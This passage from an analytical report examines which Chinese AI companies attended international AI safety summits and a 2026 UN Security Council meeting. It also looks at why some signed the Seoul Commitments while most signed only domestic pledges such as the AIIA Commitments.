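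The limits also affected companies. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading developers agreed on testing models before release. Neither China nor any Chinese company took part in that session, where developers made promises to governments, though Alibaba and Tencent may have attended everything open to them.

### Seoul

The hosts of the Seoul summit made a similar division. They invited China only to the ministers' meeting on 22 May 2024, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The day before, national leaders had met online with selected company representatives, who presented the safety measures they had taken.

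Tencent attended the ministers' meeting. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which sent its parliamentary vice-minister, listed Tencent among the companies there and China among the governments. Its list of companies ends with "etc.", so other Chinese companies may have attended too. Zhipu is the obvious candidate, since it had joined the company pledge announced the previous day. But a company can agree to a pledge by email, so Zhipu may have signed without sending anyone to either session.

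Chinese researchers also attended. The UK government's list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The government updated the list on 13 June, three weeks after the summit, so it is better evidence of who took part than the Bletchley list.

Attendance and signing were only loosely connected, even for governments. The same list names 20 governments, and all except China also appear in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China sent a delegation to discuss the text but didn't sign it. Eight countries that aren't on the list also signed, apparently without sending anyone: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria.

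### Paris and New Delhi

China sent a more senior official to Paris in February 2025, Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, who attended as President Xi's representative. China signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused to.

The best-documented fact about Chinese companies at the Paris summit is that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng turned down his invitation. DeepSeek could still have sent someone else, and other companies could have gone without attracting attention. Paris also hosted days of side events, including the launch of CnAISDA. An Alibaba or Zhipu employee who spoke at a side event would have been in Paris for the summit but might not appear on a list of official participants.

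Attendance information for the New Delhi summit is missing for every Chinese company. China and the United States both endorsed the summit's closing declaration. The summit opened on 16 February 2026, the eve of Lunar New Year, when most Chinese offices are closing for at least a week. Even a complete attendance list with no Chinese companies on it would be hard to interpret, because their staff might have been on holiday.

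### The Security Council invitation

The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026 is the best documented of the five, and the only one for which there are reports of Chinese companies being asked to speak. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting for a briefing by outside experts, and its foreign minister chaired it. According to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI.

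Companies have no right to address the Council. Its rules let it invite people it considers competent to supply information, and the country holding the presidency usually proposes the speakers and consults the other members. A proposed speaker may therefore not appear because they decline, the presiding country changes its plans, or another member objects.

Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences briefed the UN Security Council at its first meeting on AI, in July 2023, alongside Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic. Zeng works for a state research body, not a company that sells models.

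On 22 September 2026, the day before the meeting, Reuters cited two anonymous sources in reporting that DeepSeek would speak to the Council about the risks of AI, as relayed in *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026). One source said that DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies, including Moonshot, had been invited, but that the plans could still change at the last minute. The same source did not expect Liang to go himself. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had responded to Reuters' questions.

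That same day, a French official named four speakers, none of them from DeepSeek or Moonshot, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). They were Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. Reuters' preview on the day of the meeting, published in The Jerusalem Post as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*, named the same people and didn't mention either company.

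Chinese outlets were still reporting the invitation. Red Star News (红星新闻), a Chengdu outlet, reported in *联合国安理会将讨论AI安全问题，中美AI巨头公司受邀出席* (2026) that DeepSeek and Moonshot would be invited to speak, but that the arrangements were not final. Coverage in Global Times was more positive. Zhang's *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (2026) quoted Chinese experts who saw the invitation as a sign of Chinese firms' growing role in global discussions. One of them, the economist Liu Gang, said that meaningful governance required all the major technology players. The article appeared at 9:11 p.m. Beijing time, or 9:11 a.m. in New York.

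These articles add little evidence that Moonshot and other Chinese companies were invited. Global Times credited Reuters, and Red Star's details closely match Reuters' report, so the claim appears to come from one anonymous person.

Accounts written after the meeting agree on who spoke. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) and the Associated Press's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) both counted executives from three companies and named Altman, Amodei and Delangue. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarised the remarks of Bengio and the three executives. Xinhua's Chinese-language report named the same four as the invited speakers and then gave the remarks of China's ambassador, Fu Cong. As China's state news agency, Xinhua would be very unlikely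 to omit a Chinese company that had just addressed the Security Council.

None of these reports mentions a written statement from DeepSeek or Moonshot, or an employee of either company attending. The UN's verbatim record of the session, the Council's 10,228th, is the definitive source for who spoke, but it would not show whether a company watched from the gallery or declined an invitation.

The news reports give no reason for the change either. Several explanations fit the known facts:

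- **There was never a firm invitation.** French diplomats may have sounded out Chinese companies without offering them a place, and Reuters' sources may have taken this for an invitation. The French official's list of four, given on the day Reuters published its story, fits this explanation. It also fits a late withdrawal.
- **The companies declined.** Liang avoids publicity, and both companies were reportedly facing the CAC's investigation that month. France's concept note for the session stressed malicious use and loss of control, and two companies that publish their models' weights might have expected awkward questions about the first of these.
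- **Chinese officials refused permission.** Leading AI staff already needed approval to travel abroad. But Amodei and Delangue spoke by video link, so a travel restriction alone would not have kept a Chinese company from speaking. Officials would have had to object to the speech itself, or the company would have had to assume that they did.
- **Beijing wanted its diplomats to do the talking.** Xi was on his way to Washington for a state visit, and the two governments had been discussing a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. An unscripted remark from a company that week could have caused trouble.
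- **Someone on the Council objected, or France changed its mind.** No report suggests that this happened, but consultations over speakers normally take place in private.

The Global Times article is some evidence that officials had not forbidden the companies to accept the invitation, because a party newspaper would be unlikely to praise the invitation if its editors knew of a ban. But the editors may not have known. The officials who supervise the press do not approve engineers' trips or companies' speeches, and the article was based on a foreign news report that was already out of date.

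### Attending and signing

Chinese companies are confirmed to have attended only meetings where the Chinese government was also present. But the government sent representatives to at least four of the five meetings, so there is little basis for judging whether companies attend only when it does. That would require evidence from a meeting the government skipped or could not enter.

The leaders' session in Seoul is the closest thing to a test of whether a Chinese developer can take part without its government. China was not invited, and Zhipu's signature became public the same day. If the select group of company representatives at the session included someone from Zhipu, a Chinese developer has already done so. The summit's organisers could easily confirm whether Zhipu was there.

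No Chinese company is known to have taken part in the Security Council meeting in New York, which shows that a government presence is not enough to bring companies in. China has a permanent seat on the Council, and Zhang notes that its foreign ministry had called the UN the main channel for governing AI a week before the meeting. If attendance depended only on where Beijing felt comfortable, this should have been the easiest of the five meetings for Chinese companies to join. Two were on the list for Bletchley, even though the hosts there openly kept China out of some sessions.

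The difference may be partly due to what each meeting required of the companies. A delegate at Bletchley could listen among dozens of others, whereas at the Council DeepSeek would have been one of a handful of speakers, on the record, alongside the Chinese ambassador. Journalists would have looked for differences between their statements, and a company might have wanted to avoid that even if it had no objection to attending.

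Tencent attended one of the AI safety meetings that foreign governments held in 2023 and 2024, and a Chinese government delegation was present. There can't have been a general ban on Chinese AI companies joining such meetings in those years, which counts against one strong version of the claim that Beijing decides. A ban could have come later, as controls on travel tightened, but gaps in the attendance records for Paris and New Delhi make that hard to check.

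Attendance at these meetings is weak evidence that Chinese companies are free to sign international commitments. Alibaba and Tencent, the two with the best-documented attendance, have not signed the Seoul Commitments, and none of the three Chinese signatories is confirmed to have attended any of the meetings. However, there are so few companies and so many gaps in the attendance records that one more confirmed attendee could change this pattern.

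Officials who let a Chinese company attend a summit might still have good reasons to object to its signing a commitment. A delegate who attends promises nothing and brings home useful information about what foreign governments and competitors are planning. Officials could welcome that and still dislike a Chinese company accepting standards announced by Britain and South Korea. The signature would also stay on a foreign government's website, where a regulator who takes office years later could find it and ask who approved it.

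## Which Chinese companies signed, and what explains the pattern

Zhipu was one of the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul Commitments in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025. Beijing therefore does not bar all Chinese companies from signing foreign commitments, though it may still decide which ones can. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign. Two earlier cases help explain their absence: Baidu joined an American-led AI ethics body in 2018, and ByteDance's TikTok signed an accord on deceptive election content in 2024.

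### The Seoul list

Zhipu was the only Chinese company in the UK government's announcement of 21 May 2024. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, contributed a short statement about the "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety". He didn't mention officials, but a company would be unlikely to describe its dealings with regulators in a British press release. Even if Zhipu had said it consulted Beijing, it might have done so only because the commitments invite signatories to take input from their home governments.

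Three prominent people in Chinese AI also praised the commitments in the same announcement: Ya-Qin Zhang, a dean at Tsinghua University; Zeng Yi, head of the Center for Long-term AI, who had briefed the Security Council the year before; and Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI. Tsinghua is a state university, and Zhipu grew out of one of its laboratories. If officials had signaled that the pledge was off limits, Zhang would probably not have welcomed it on a British government website. Supporting the pledge seems to have been politically safe in May 2024, at least for well-connected academics, though they took on no obligations by praising it.

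MiniMax and 01.AI appeared on the list three days before the Paris summit opened. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) asked the British technology ministry for comment but got no reply, so it is unclear when the two companies agreed to join or which side approached the other.

As of June 2026, the update log on the UK government's page for the commitments recorded no further additions. No Chinese company joined between February 2025 and June 2026, but apparently no company from anywhere else did either, so the lack of new Chinese signatories is poor evidence that Beijing became stricter.

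Three of the twenty signatories are Chinese, more than from any other country except the United States, which has eleven. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have two each, and France and Canada have one each. But most of China's leading developers have not signed. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a review of safety disclosures by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which covered nine of them. Of the nine, only Zhipu and MiniMax have signed. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun, a Shanghai start-up, have not.

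The third signatory, 01.AI, was not on SemiAnalysis's list. In January 2025, the month before its name appeared on the British page, it said it would stop pursuing the largest models. It therefore gave up little by promising to halt any frontier model that proved too dangerous.

Singer reports that the organisers approached Chinese firms before the summit but doesn't name the firms, so this does little to explain the gap. Some of the absent companies may not have been invited.

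Singer published his account on 28 January 2025 and hoped that more Chinese firms would sign in Paris. Two did so within ten days, but they did not include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent or Alibaba, the developers whose models he had singled out as being at the frontier.

These companies do sign some pledges. DeepSeek was one of seventeen companies that signed the domestic AIIA Commitments in December 2024, and Alibaba and Tencent joined the CAICT convention on AI agents that ChinaTechNews reported in November 2026. Whatever kept them off the Seoul list is specific to that pledge or to foreign pledges in general.

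### The New Delhi commitments

The next summit pledge for AI companies was much less demanding. On 19 February 2026, during the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Companies that endorsed them promised to publish, by the next summit, anonymised and aggregated findings on how people use AI, and to improve how they test models in different languages and cultural settings.

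No Chinese company appears among the known signatories. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's review of the summit, lists seven North American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere) and four Indian ones (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket). It introduces the list with "including", so there may be others. Fortune (2026) described the participants only as Indian companies alongside global frontier AI firms. A Chinese signature would have been news, and a consultancy writing for international businesses would probably have mentioned it, but an official list would be better evidence.

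If the strict terms of the Seoul Commitments had been the main obstacle for Alibaba or DeepSeek, the New Delhi text should have been easier to sign, since it has no risk thresholds and no promise to withhold a dangerous model. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, published by the American think tank IAPS, called the commitments "fairly mild from a frontier AI perspective". A Chinese developer with a large multilingual model could have used the second promise to advertise it.

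Chinese companies might have missed this one for several ordinary reasons. The announcement came in the week of Lunar New Year, which IAPS suggests as one possible reason that China sent a smaller delegation than it had to Paris. Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, led the delegation. Reports before the summit said that China meant to observe and learn without dominating the discussion, so its companies may have chosen to keep a low profile too. India has also blocked TikTok and many other Chinese apps since 2020, which leaves Chinese firms with less business there to protect. It isn't known whether the Indian organisers invited any Chinese companies.

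The American and Indian companies could treat the pledge as part of a much larger commercial event. The Asia Group lists big investments and partnerships by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at the same summit, and new Indian models from Sarvam AI. India also joined Pax Silica that week, an American-led alliance that aims to reduce dependence on Chinese supply chains. A Chinese executive could reasonably have concluded that the summit was not meant for Chinese companies.

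### Baidu and the Partnership on AI

A large Chinese company could once join a foreign AI body openly, as Baidu did in October 2018 when it became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI. The Partnership is an American-led group of companies, universities and charities, set up in 2016 to study and share good practice in AI. Its members endorse tenets on matters such as safety and privacy.

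Baidu was a prominent company with close ties to state policy. Dai, writing in the South China Morning Post, called it "a national champion in artificial intelligence". The year before, the science ministry had chosen it to lead a national platform for self-driving cars. Its commitment is therefore evidence against the view that officials tolerate foreign commitments only from companies too small to matter.

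In the announcement on its website, the Partnership on AI called Baidu's membership the beginning of its "entrance into China" and said it would add more Chinese members. Baidu was to join the group's working groups, one of which dealt with safety-critical AI. Baidu's president, Ya-Qin Zhang, said that the effects of AI crossed borders and that the company wanted to share its insights and learn from international peers. Six years later, Zhang, by then at Tsinghua, praised the Seoul Commitments.

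No other Chinese company followed Baidu into the Partnership, and Baidu left in 2020. According to IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, the Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, said Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to resume its membership in 2021. Baidu said it was discussing renewal and still shared the Partnership's vision.

The membership fee was small for Baidu. *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites Wired's estimate that businesses paid a few hundred thousand dollars for membership. Baidu's 2019 revenue was $15.4 billion, so a $300,000 fee would have equaled about ten minutes of revenue. Both accounts say experts suspected that tension between the United States and China was the real reason Baidu left.

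The experts' suspicion is plausible, but it is unclear who would have applied the pressure. By 2020 Washington had put several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Baidu could have decided that belonging to an American-led group had become uncomfortable, or less useful, without hearing from any Chinese official. The financial explanation is also possible. Baidu had reported its first quarterly loss as a listed company in 2019. Managers cutting costs often start with memberships that nobody defends, and Ya-Qin Zhang, who had spoken for the membership when Baidu joined, retired in October 2019.

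Baidu's entry is therefore more informative than its exit. It shows that a politically important Chinese company could join an American-led AI group and remain a member for more than a year. But relations between the US and China were much better in 2018 than they are now, and officials worried less about AI before ChatGPT.

### TikTok and the election accord

On 16 February 2024, three months before Zhipu's signature, TikTok and nineteen other technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference (AI Elections Accord, *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, 2024). The accord covered AI-generated audio, video and images that fake what candidates say or mislead people about how to vote. The companies made eight commitments, including assessing their models for this risk, trying to detect such content on their platforms and telling the public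 what they did about it. The commitments applied only where relevant to a company's services.

The number of signatories later grew to 27, according to the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*. TikTok is the only signatory with a Chinese parent company. The parent, ByteDance, didn't sign in its own name.

TikTok had a clear commercial reason to sign. It doesn't operate in mainland China, where ByteDance runs a separate app, Douyin. TikTok's users and advertisers are in the countries whose elections the accord was meant to protect. American politicians were also accusing it of being a channel for Chinese influence, and less than four weeks after the signing, the House of Representatives passed a bill to force ByteDance to sell the app or see it banned. Refusing to join a pledge against election deception would have been very awkward then.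 Theo Bertram, TikTok's vice-president for public policy in Europe, spoke for the company and presented the accord as a continuation of its existing work on elections.

The case is less clear as a test of Beijing's control. ByteDance is a Chinese company, and China had already shown that it cared about TikTok by restricting the export of recommendation algorithms in 2020, when Washington first tried to force a sale. But officials may regard TikTok's promises about elections abroad as a foreign matter. The accord also didn't require ByteDance to disclose anything about Doubao or its other Chinese AI products, whereas signing the Seoul Commitments might.

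### Three explanations

If officials vetoed all foreign pledges, no Chinese company would have signed one. If they tolerated pledges only from small firms, the signatories would be start-ups rather than large groups. If companies signed for commercial reasons, the signatories would be those that want foreign customers or capital. The table compares these predictions with what happened.

| Case | Blanket veto | Tolerance of small firms | Commercial motive |
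|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI sign the Seoul Commitments | Against | Fits | Fits MiniMax best |
| Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance do not | Fits | Fits | Against |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot do not | Fits | Not explained | Fits in 2024, less well later |
| No known Chinese signatory at New Delhi | Fits | Not explained | Fits weakly |
| Baidu joins the Partnership on AI, 2018 | Against | Against | Fits |
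| Baidu leaves, 2020 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| TikTok signs the election accord, 2024 | Against, unless foreign subsidiaries are exempt | Against | Fits |

Four Chinese companies have joined an international AI commitment or body under their own names, not counting TikTok, which officials may treat as foreign, so Beijing does not impose a blanket veto. It could still be refusing by default and making exceptions, but any list of signatories would be consistent with that explanation, so this list is not evidence for it.

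The possibility that officials began vetoing signatures in early 2025 is harder to dismiss. All the known Chinese signatures came before the Wall Street Journal reported the travel advice to AI leaders on 28 February 2025, and DeepSeek's success that January had given officials a new reason to pay attention to the industry. No Chinese company is known to have signed either the Seoul or the New Delhi text since then. But the Seoul list stopped growing for everyone, so New Delhi is the only real test, and its announcement fell in a Chinese holiday week, which could also explain the lack of Chinese signatures.

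Tolerance of small firms fits the Seoul list, since three start-ups signed and none of the four large groups did, but the pattern could easily be chance. SemiAnalysis's nine developers and 01.AI make ten companies, six of them start-ups. If three of the ten had signed at random, all three would be start-ups in 20 of the 120 possible combinations, or one time in six.

Officials also probably wouldn't have seen Zhipu as small in the relevant sense. By May 2024 it had funding from the state, Tencent, Xiaomi and companies in the Alibaba group. Alibaba and Tencent had also invested in MiniMax, so two of the large groups that didn't sign held shares in two start-ups that did. Such investments don't predict who signs, because Alibaba also backs Moonshot, which didn't. But they suggest that Alibaba and Tencent didn't consider the pledge dangerous enough to stop the start-ups from signing, if they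 had the power to do so.

The split between start-ups and large groups could also arise without official tolerance. Alibaba and Tencent have payment, cloud, media and games businesses under many regulators, and both had recently been through the government's crackdown on technology companies. Signing puts more of their business at risk than it would for a start-up with a chatbot. They also have bigger legal departments, which tend to ask what the company gains from a promise before letting it sign, whereas a start-up founder who likes the idea can simply agree.

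Commercial motives explain well why MiniMax signed. Its companion app, Talkie, had many American users in 2024, and by the time it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, the company earned most of its revenue outside China. Zhipu sold mainly to Chinese businesses and public bodies, so foreign customers are a less convincing reason for it to sign. Foreign capital may have mattered more. The Financial Times reported at the end of May 2024 that Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi oil company Aramco, was investing in Zhipu, and signing alongside Google and OpenAI may have helped with such an investor. Signing didn't stop the US government from adding Zhipu to the Entity List eight months later.

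Two of the start-ups that didn't sign, Moonshot and DeepSeek, also fit this pattern, because they had few foreigners to reassure in 2024. Moonshot's Kimi chatbot served mostly Chinese users that year, and DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. DeepSeek's position changed in January 2025, when its app became popular around the world and several governments began restricting it on official devices. A company looking for foreign goodwill had good reason to sign then, but DeepSeek still didn't sign.

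Alibaba is a more serious problem for the commercial explanation. It sells cloud computing and consumer goods in many countries, its shares trade in New York, and developers around the world build on its Qwen models. If commercial interests explained the pattern, Alibaba should have been among the first Chinese companies to sign. Baidu also has shares in New York, and it joined the Partnership on AI when it wanted to be part of the American research world, but it isn't on the Seoul list.

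The two remaining explanations work better together. A company may sign when the goodwill it expects to gain abroad outweighs what it could lose at home. MiniMax had foreign users and only a small Chinese business to risk. TikTok's entire market was abroad. Alibaba would gain something from signing, but its foreign customers already know it, and its domestic business is enormous. Baidu faced little political risk when it joined an American group in 2018, but by 2020 it faced more risk for less benefit. On this account, companies can decide for themselves, but they consider how officials might react.

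This combined account has a weakness, which is that it was developed after the cases it explains. Given suitable assumptions about what each company feared and wanted, it could have explained a different list just as well. If Alibaba had signed and MiniMax hadn't, the natural explanation would be that Alibaba had the most foreign business and enough political weight to take the risk, while MiniMax, as a young company, had to avoid annoying its regulator.

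Personal connections could also explain some of the signatures. Kai-Fu Lee worked at Google and Microsoft before he founded 01.AI, and Ya-Qin Zhang was a senior Microsoft executive before he went to Baidu. People with such careers know the organisers of international pledges, directly or through others, and may see joining as routine. Zhipu had ties to Tsinghua, where several of China's best-known advocates of AI safety work. MiniMax has no equally obvious link.

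## The pledges Chinese companies sign at home

Most of the companies missing from the Seoul list have signed a similar pledge in China. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek and ByteDance's cloud business joined the AIIA Commitments in December 2024, as did the three Seoul signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Moonshot was the only one of the nine main developers that did not join. The domestic pledge had a different sponsor and leaves out the hardest promise in the Seoul text, and either difference could explain why so many companies signed only the domestic one.

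### How a domestic pledge is made

A domestic pledge usually starts with a priority that the party or a ministry has announced. A research institute such as CAICT drafts the text, an industry alliance collects signatures, and regulators may later turn parts of the pledge into binding rules.

The drafting and signing of the AIIA Commitments are well documented. According to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, the institute drafted and released the pledge through the alliance. The two bodies are hard to tell apart, since CAICT runs the alliance's secretariat and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. A company invited by the alliance is in effect being invited by a research arm of MIIT, the industry ministry.

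The ministry's role is mostly inferred. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the Third Plenum, a major party meeting in 2024, called for an AI safety supervision system. The pledge appeared five months later, but no published document shows that MIIT ordered CAICT to write it. Singer describes the government's backing as "implicit".

Companies also have some influence on what CAICT writes. In its 2026 report, CAICT thanked Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile for their help, and all four had signed the pledge. If CAICT also consulted them on the pledge, they had a chance to remove anything they would have found hard to keep.

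The alliance's first pledge is the usual example of how a voluntary text can lead to law. According to New America's *Translation* (2019), the alliance released a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline in the AI industry on 31 May 2019 and took comments from members and the public until 30 June. The draft was fairly general and included the official phrase "secure/safe and controllable". CAICT officials led the working groups behind the pledge. Singer sees those groups' 2019 and 2020 recommendations as the foundation for the later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

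The rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and those on synthetic media in January 2023. The CAC, the internet regulator, issued both jointly with MIIT and other agencies. Under the first, platforms that can sway public opinion must register their algorithms, and users can switch off personalised recommendations. The second requires labels on synthetic media that could mislead people.

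Both rules are much more specific than a general self-discipline pledge, and the CAC had its own reasons to write them. The party's main newspaper was already attacking algorithmic news feeds in 2017, two years before the alliance published its draft. The working groups may have supplied technical advice and vocabulary for rules that were coming anyway. Even so, a company that took part would have learned early what worried officials and could have argued about the details.

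### The AIIA Commitments

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists its first seventeen signatories by their registered names, so some are easy to miss in English. "Beijing DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, "Shanghai Xiyu" is MiniMax, and ByteDance appears only through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. The other general-purpose developers are Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Zhipu and 01.AI. SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Fourth Paradigm are older AI specialists. Huawei, the payments company Ant Group and the security company 360 also signed, along with two state-owned telecoms businesses, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary.

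They made six commitments:

1. **Organisation and risk management.** Each company names a leader responsible for safety and sets up a specialist team. It sets "realistic safety risk baselines", takes appropriate precautions with open-source releases, and manages risk throughout development and deployment.
2. **Testing.** Experts red-team each model before the company releases or updates it. For large models, the tests concentrate on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law.
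3. **Data security.** The company looks for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted material in the training data. It also encrypts operational data, restricts access to it and prevents the model from revealing secrets.
4. **Infrastructure security.** The company monitors the hardware and software its AI runs on, hires or trains people to try to break in, and prepares a plan for incidents.
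5. **Transparency.** The company discloses its safety measures and each model's abilities, uses and limits, and it warns the public of possible risks.
6. **Frontier research.** The company studies risks in new applications, including bias and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and shares what it finds.

The testing commitment mainly covers whether a model is reliable in ordinary use, such as in a hospital or a bank. A company could meet it without testing whether the model helps someone make a weapon.

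### Comparison with the Seoul Commitments

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | AIIA Commitments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Only the most capable general-purpose models | AI models in general, with extra tests for large ones | AIIA broader |
| Responsibility inside the company | Assign roles and resources; review governance | Named leader and specialist team (I) | Match |
| Risk assessment | Across the life cycle, including before and during training "as appropriate" | Across development and deployment (I) | Match |
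| Red-teaming | Internal and external, listed as good practice | By dedicated experts before each release or update (II) | Match, but AIIA does not mention outsiders |
| Public transparency | Publish a safety framework and report on progress | Disclose safety measures, abilities, limits and risks (V) | Match, but AIIA requires no framework |
| Risk thresholds | Define intolerable risk, explain the choice and check models against it | Set "baselines", with no duty to explain them (I) | Partial |
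| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model if its risk stays above the threshold | Nothing | Missing |
| Outside scrutiny | Explain what part, if any, governments and others play; share sensitive details with trusted bodies | General acceptance of oversight by "all stakeholders" | Mostly missing |
| Data security | No separate commitment | Poisoning, encryption and access control (III) | Added |
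| Infrastructure security | Protect unreleased model weights | Monitoring, break-in tests and incident response (IV) | AIIA broader |
| Open source | No specific clause | "Appropriate" precautions (I) | Added, but undefined |
| Deadline | Publish a framework by the Paris summit | None | Missing |

Singer found some identical language in the two texts and concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one directly. They overlap most on internal organisation, testing and disclosure, where companies signing either text commit to having a process and describing it.

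The AIIA text is stricter than the Seoul text in two respects. It covers models that lag behind the leading ones, which the Seoul definition of frontier AI may leave out. It also ties red-teaming to each release and update, whereas the Seoul text only lists it among good practices.

The added security clauses probably created little extra work for the signatories, because China's cybersecurity and data laws already required much of what they pledged. The open-source clause could matter more, since Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu all publish model weights, and a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. But under the clause, each company decides which precautions are appropriate.

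The largest gap in the AIIA Commitments is that companies don't promise to abandon a model if they can't reduce its risks enough. The "baseline" in the text could serve as a threshold, but the text doesn't specify what a company must do when a model fails to meet it. Suppose a developer finds that its new model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen, and that no safeguard fixes the problem. If this put the risk above the developer's threshold, the Seoul Commitments would require the developer to abandon the model. Under the AIIA Commitments, it could record the risk, describe its mitigation efforts, warn the public and release the model anyway.

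The British government treated the promise to stop as the most important part of the Seoul pledge. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reported that Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, stressed that companies "including from China and the UAE" had committed to it. Zhipu, the only Chinese signatory at the time, had therefore promised more abroad in May 2024 than the alliance asked of it at home in December.

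Singer suggests that the drafters left out red lines because the government, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, wanted to show that it supported AI and wouldn't overregulate it. CAICT doesn't seem to oppose thresholds in principle. In its 2026 report, it advises developers to define how much frontier risk they will accept, and gives the example of OpenAI's framework, which it describes as allowing deployment only of models rated medium risk or lower. CAICT may have left thresholds out of the pledge to attract more signatures.

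The AIIA pledge also does not mention a ministry or regulator, while the Seoul text gives home governments a role. Naming one was hardly necessary, because an institute under MIIT wrote the AIIA pledge and follows up on it.

### The 2025 revision and the disclosures

CAICT released a new version of the pledge with Tsinghua University and two other research institutions at Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025. CnAISDA, the network that represents China among foreign AI safety institutes, published it as the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the conference, reports that the first five commitments stayed the same.

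The sixth pledge now covers the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios", a term the text doesn't define. The drafters may have had chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials in mind, since Yu warned at the same session that advanced AI could help people misuse them. The new wording brings the pledge closer to foreign concerns about misuse. But the revision also dropped the references to agents, robots and "uncontrollable elements", which moved the pledge further from foreign concerns about loss of control.

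In a new seventh commitment, companies promise to take part in international discussions on AI safety and to share their experience of managing risks. The commitment doesn't include signing anything abroad.

The pledge's Chinese preamble calls self-discipline a key to gaining the trust of society, while the English one refers to the trust of "the international community". CAICT apparently expected foreigners to read the pledge as evidence that Chinese companies take safety seriously.

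Five more companies had joined the original pledge by then, bringing the total to 22. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None of the five is among China's leading developers of general-purpose models. CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026.

Eighteen of the 22 signatories disclosed what they had done to keep their promises. CAICT published 43 examples of their practices on a website, on topics such as safety teams, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. Concordia AI found the summaries "relatively generic" and of little help in understanding any particular company.

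AI Frontiers called DeepSeek "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek refused to sign, because the published text of the 2025 version names no company signatories and its preamble presents the members of CnAISDA as the initiators. If the remark refers to the disclosures instead, DeepSeek could be one of the four signatories that made none, but CAICT's report gives only the number of companies that did, without naming them.

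CAICT has said it will use testing to help implement the pledge. Its January 2026 report describes such tests as a way to verify companies' disclosures, but presents this as future work. At that point, outsiders still relied on what companies chose to submit to a website run by CAICT.

### The 2026 pacts on AI agents

Chinese industry bodies issued two more pledges in 2026, both on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. The China Internet Association released one in July on how agents collect, process and use personal data. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 other companies were the first to sign, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). Data protection matters to users because an agent that books a trip may need to see their messages and payment details, but this concern is very different from the severe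 risks that the Seoul Commitments address.

CAICT led the other, a convention that twenty organisations launched on 4 November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Of the eight measures ChinaTechNews lists, four concern trust, security, internal governance and user protection. The other four would help the market grow through shared infrastructure, compatibility between different companies' agents, wider use in industry, and broad access to the technology. The companies also agreed to accept oversight by industry associations and the public.

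Unlike the Seoul Commitments, a convention that helps its members' products work together gives companies a commercial reason to join. A company that stayed out might have less influence over the technical standards its own agents would have to meet.

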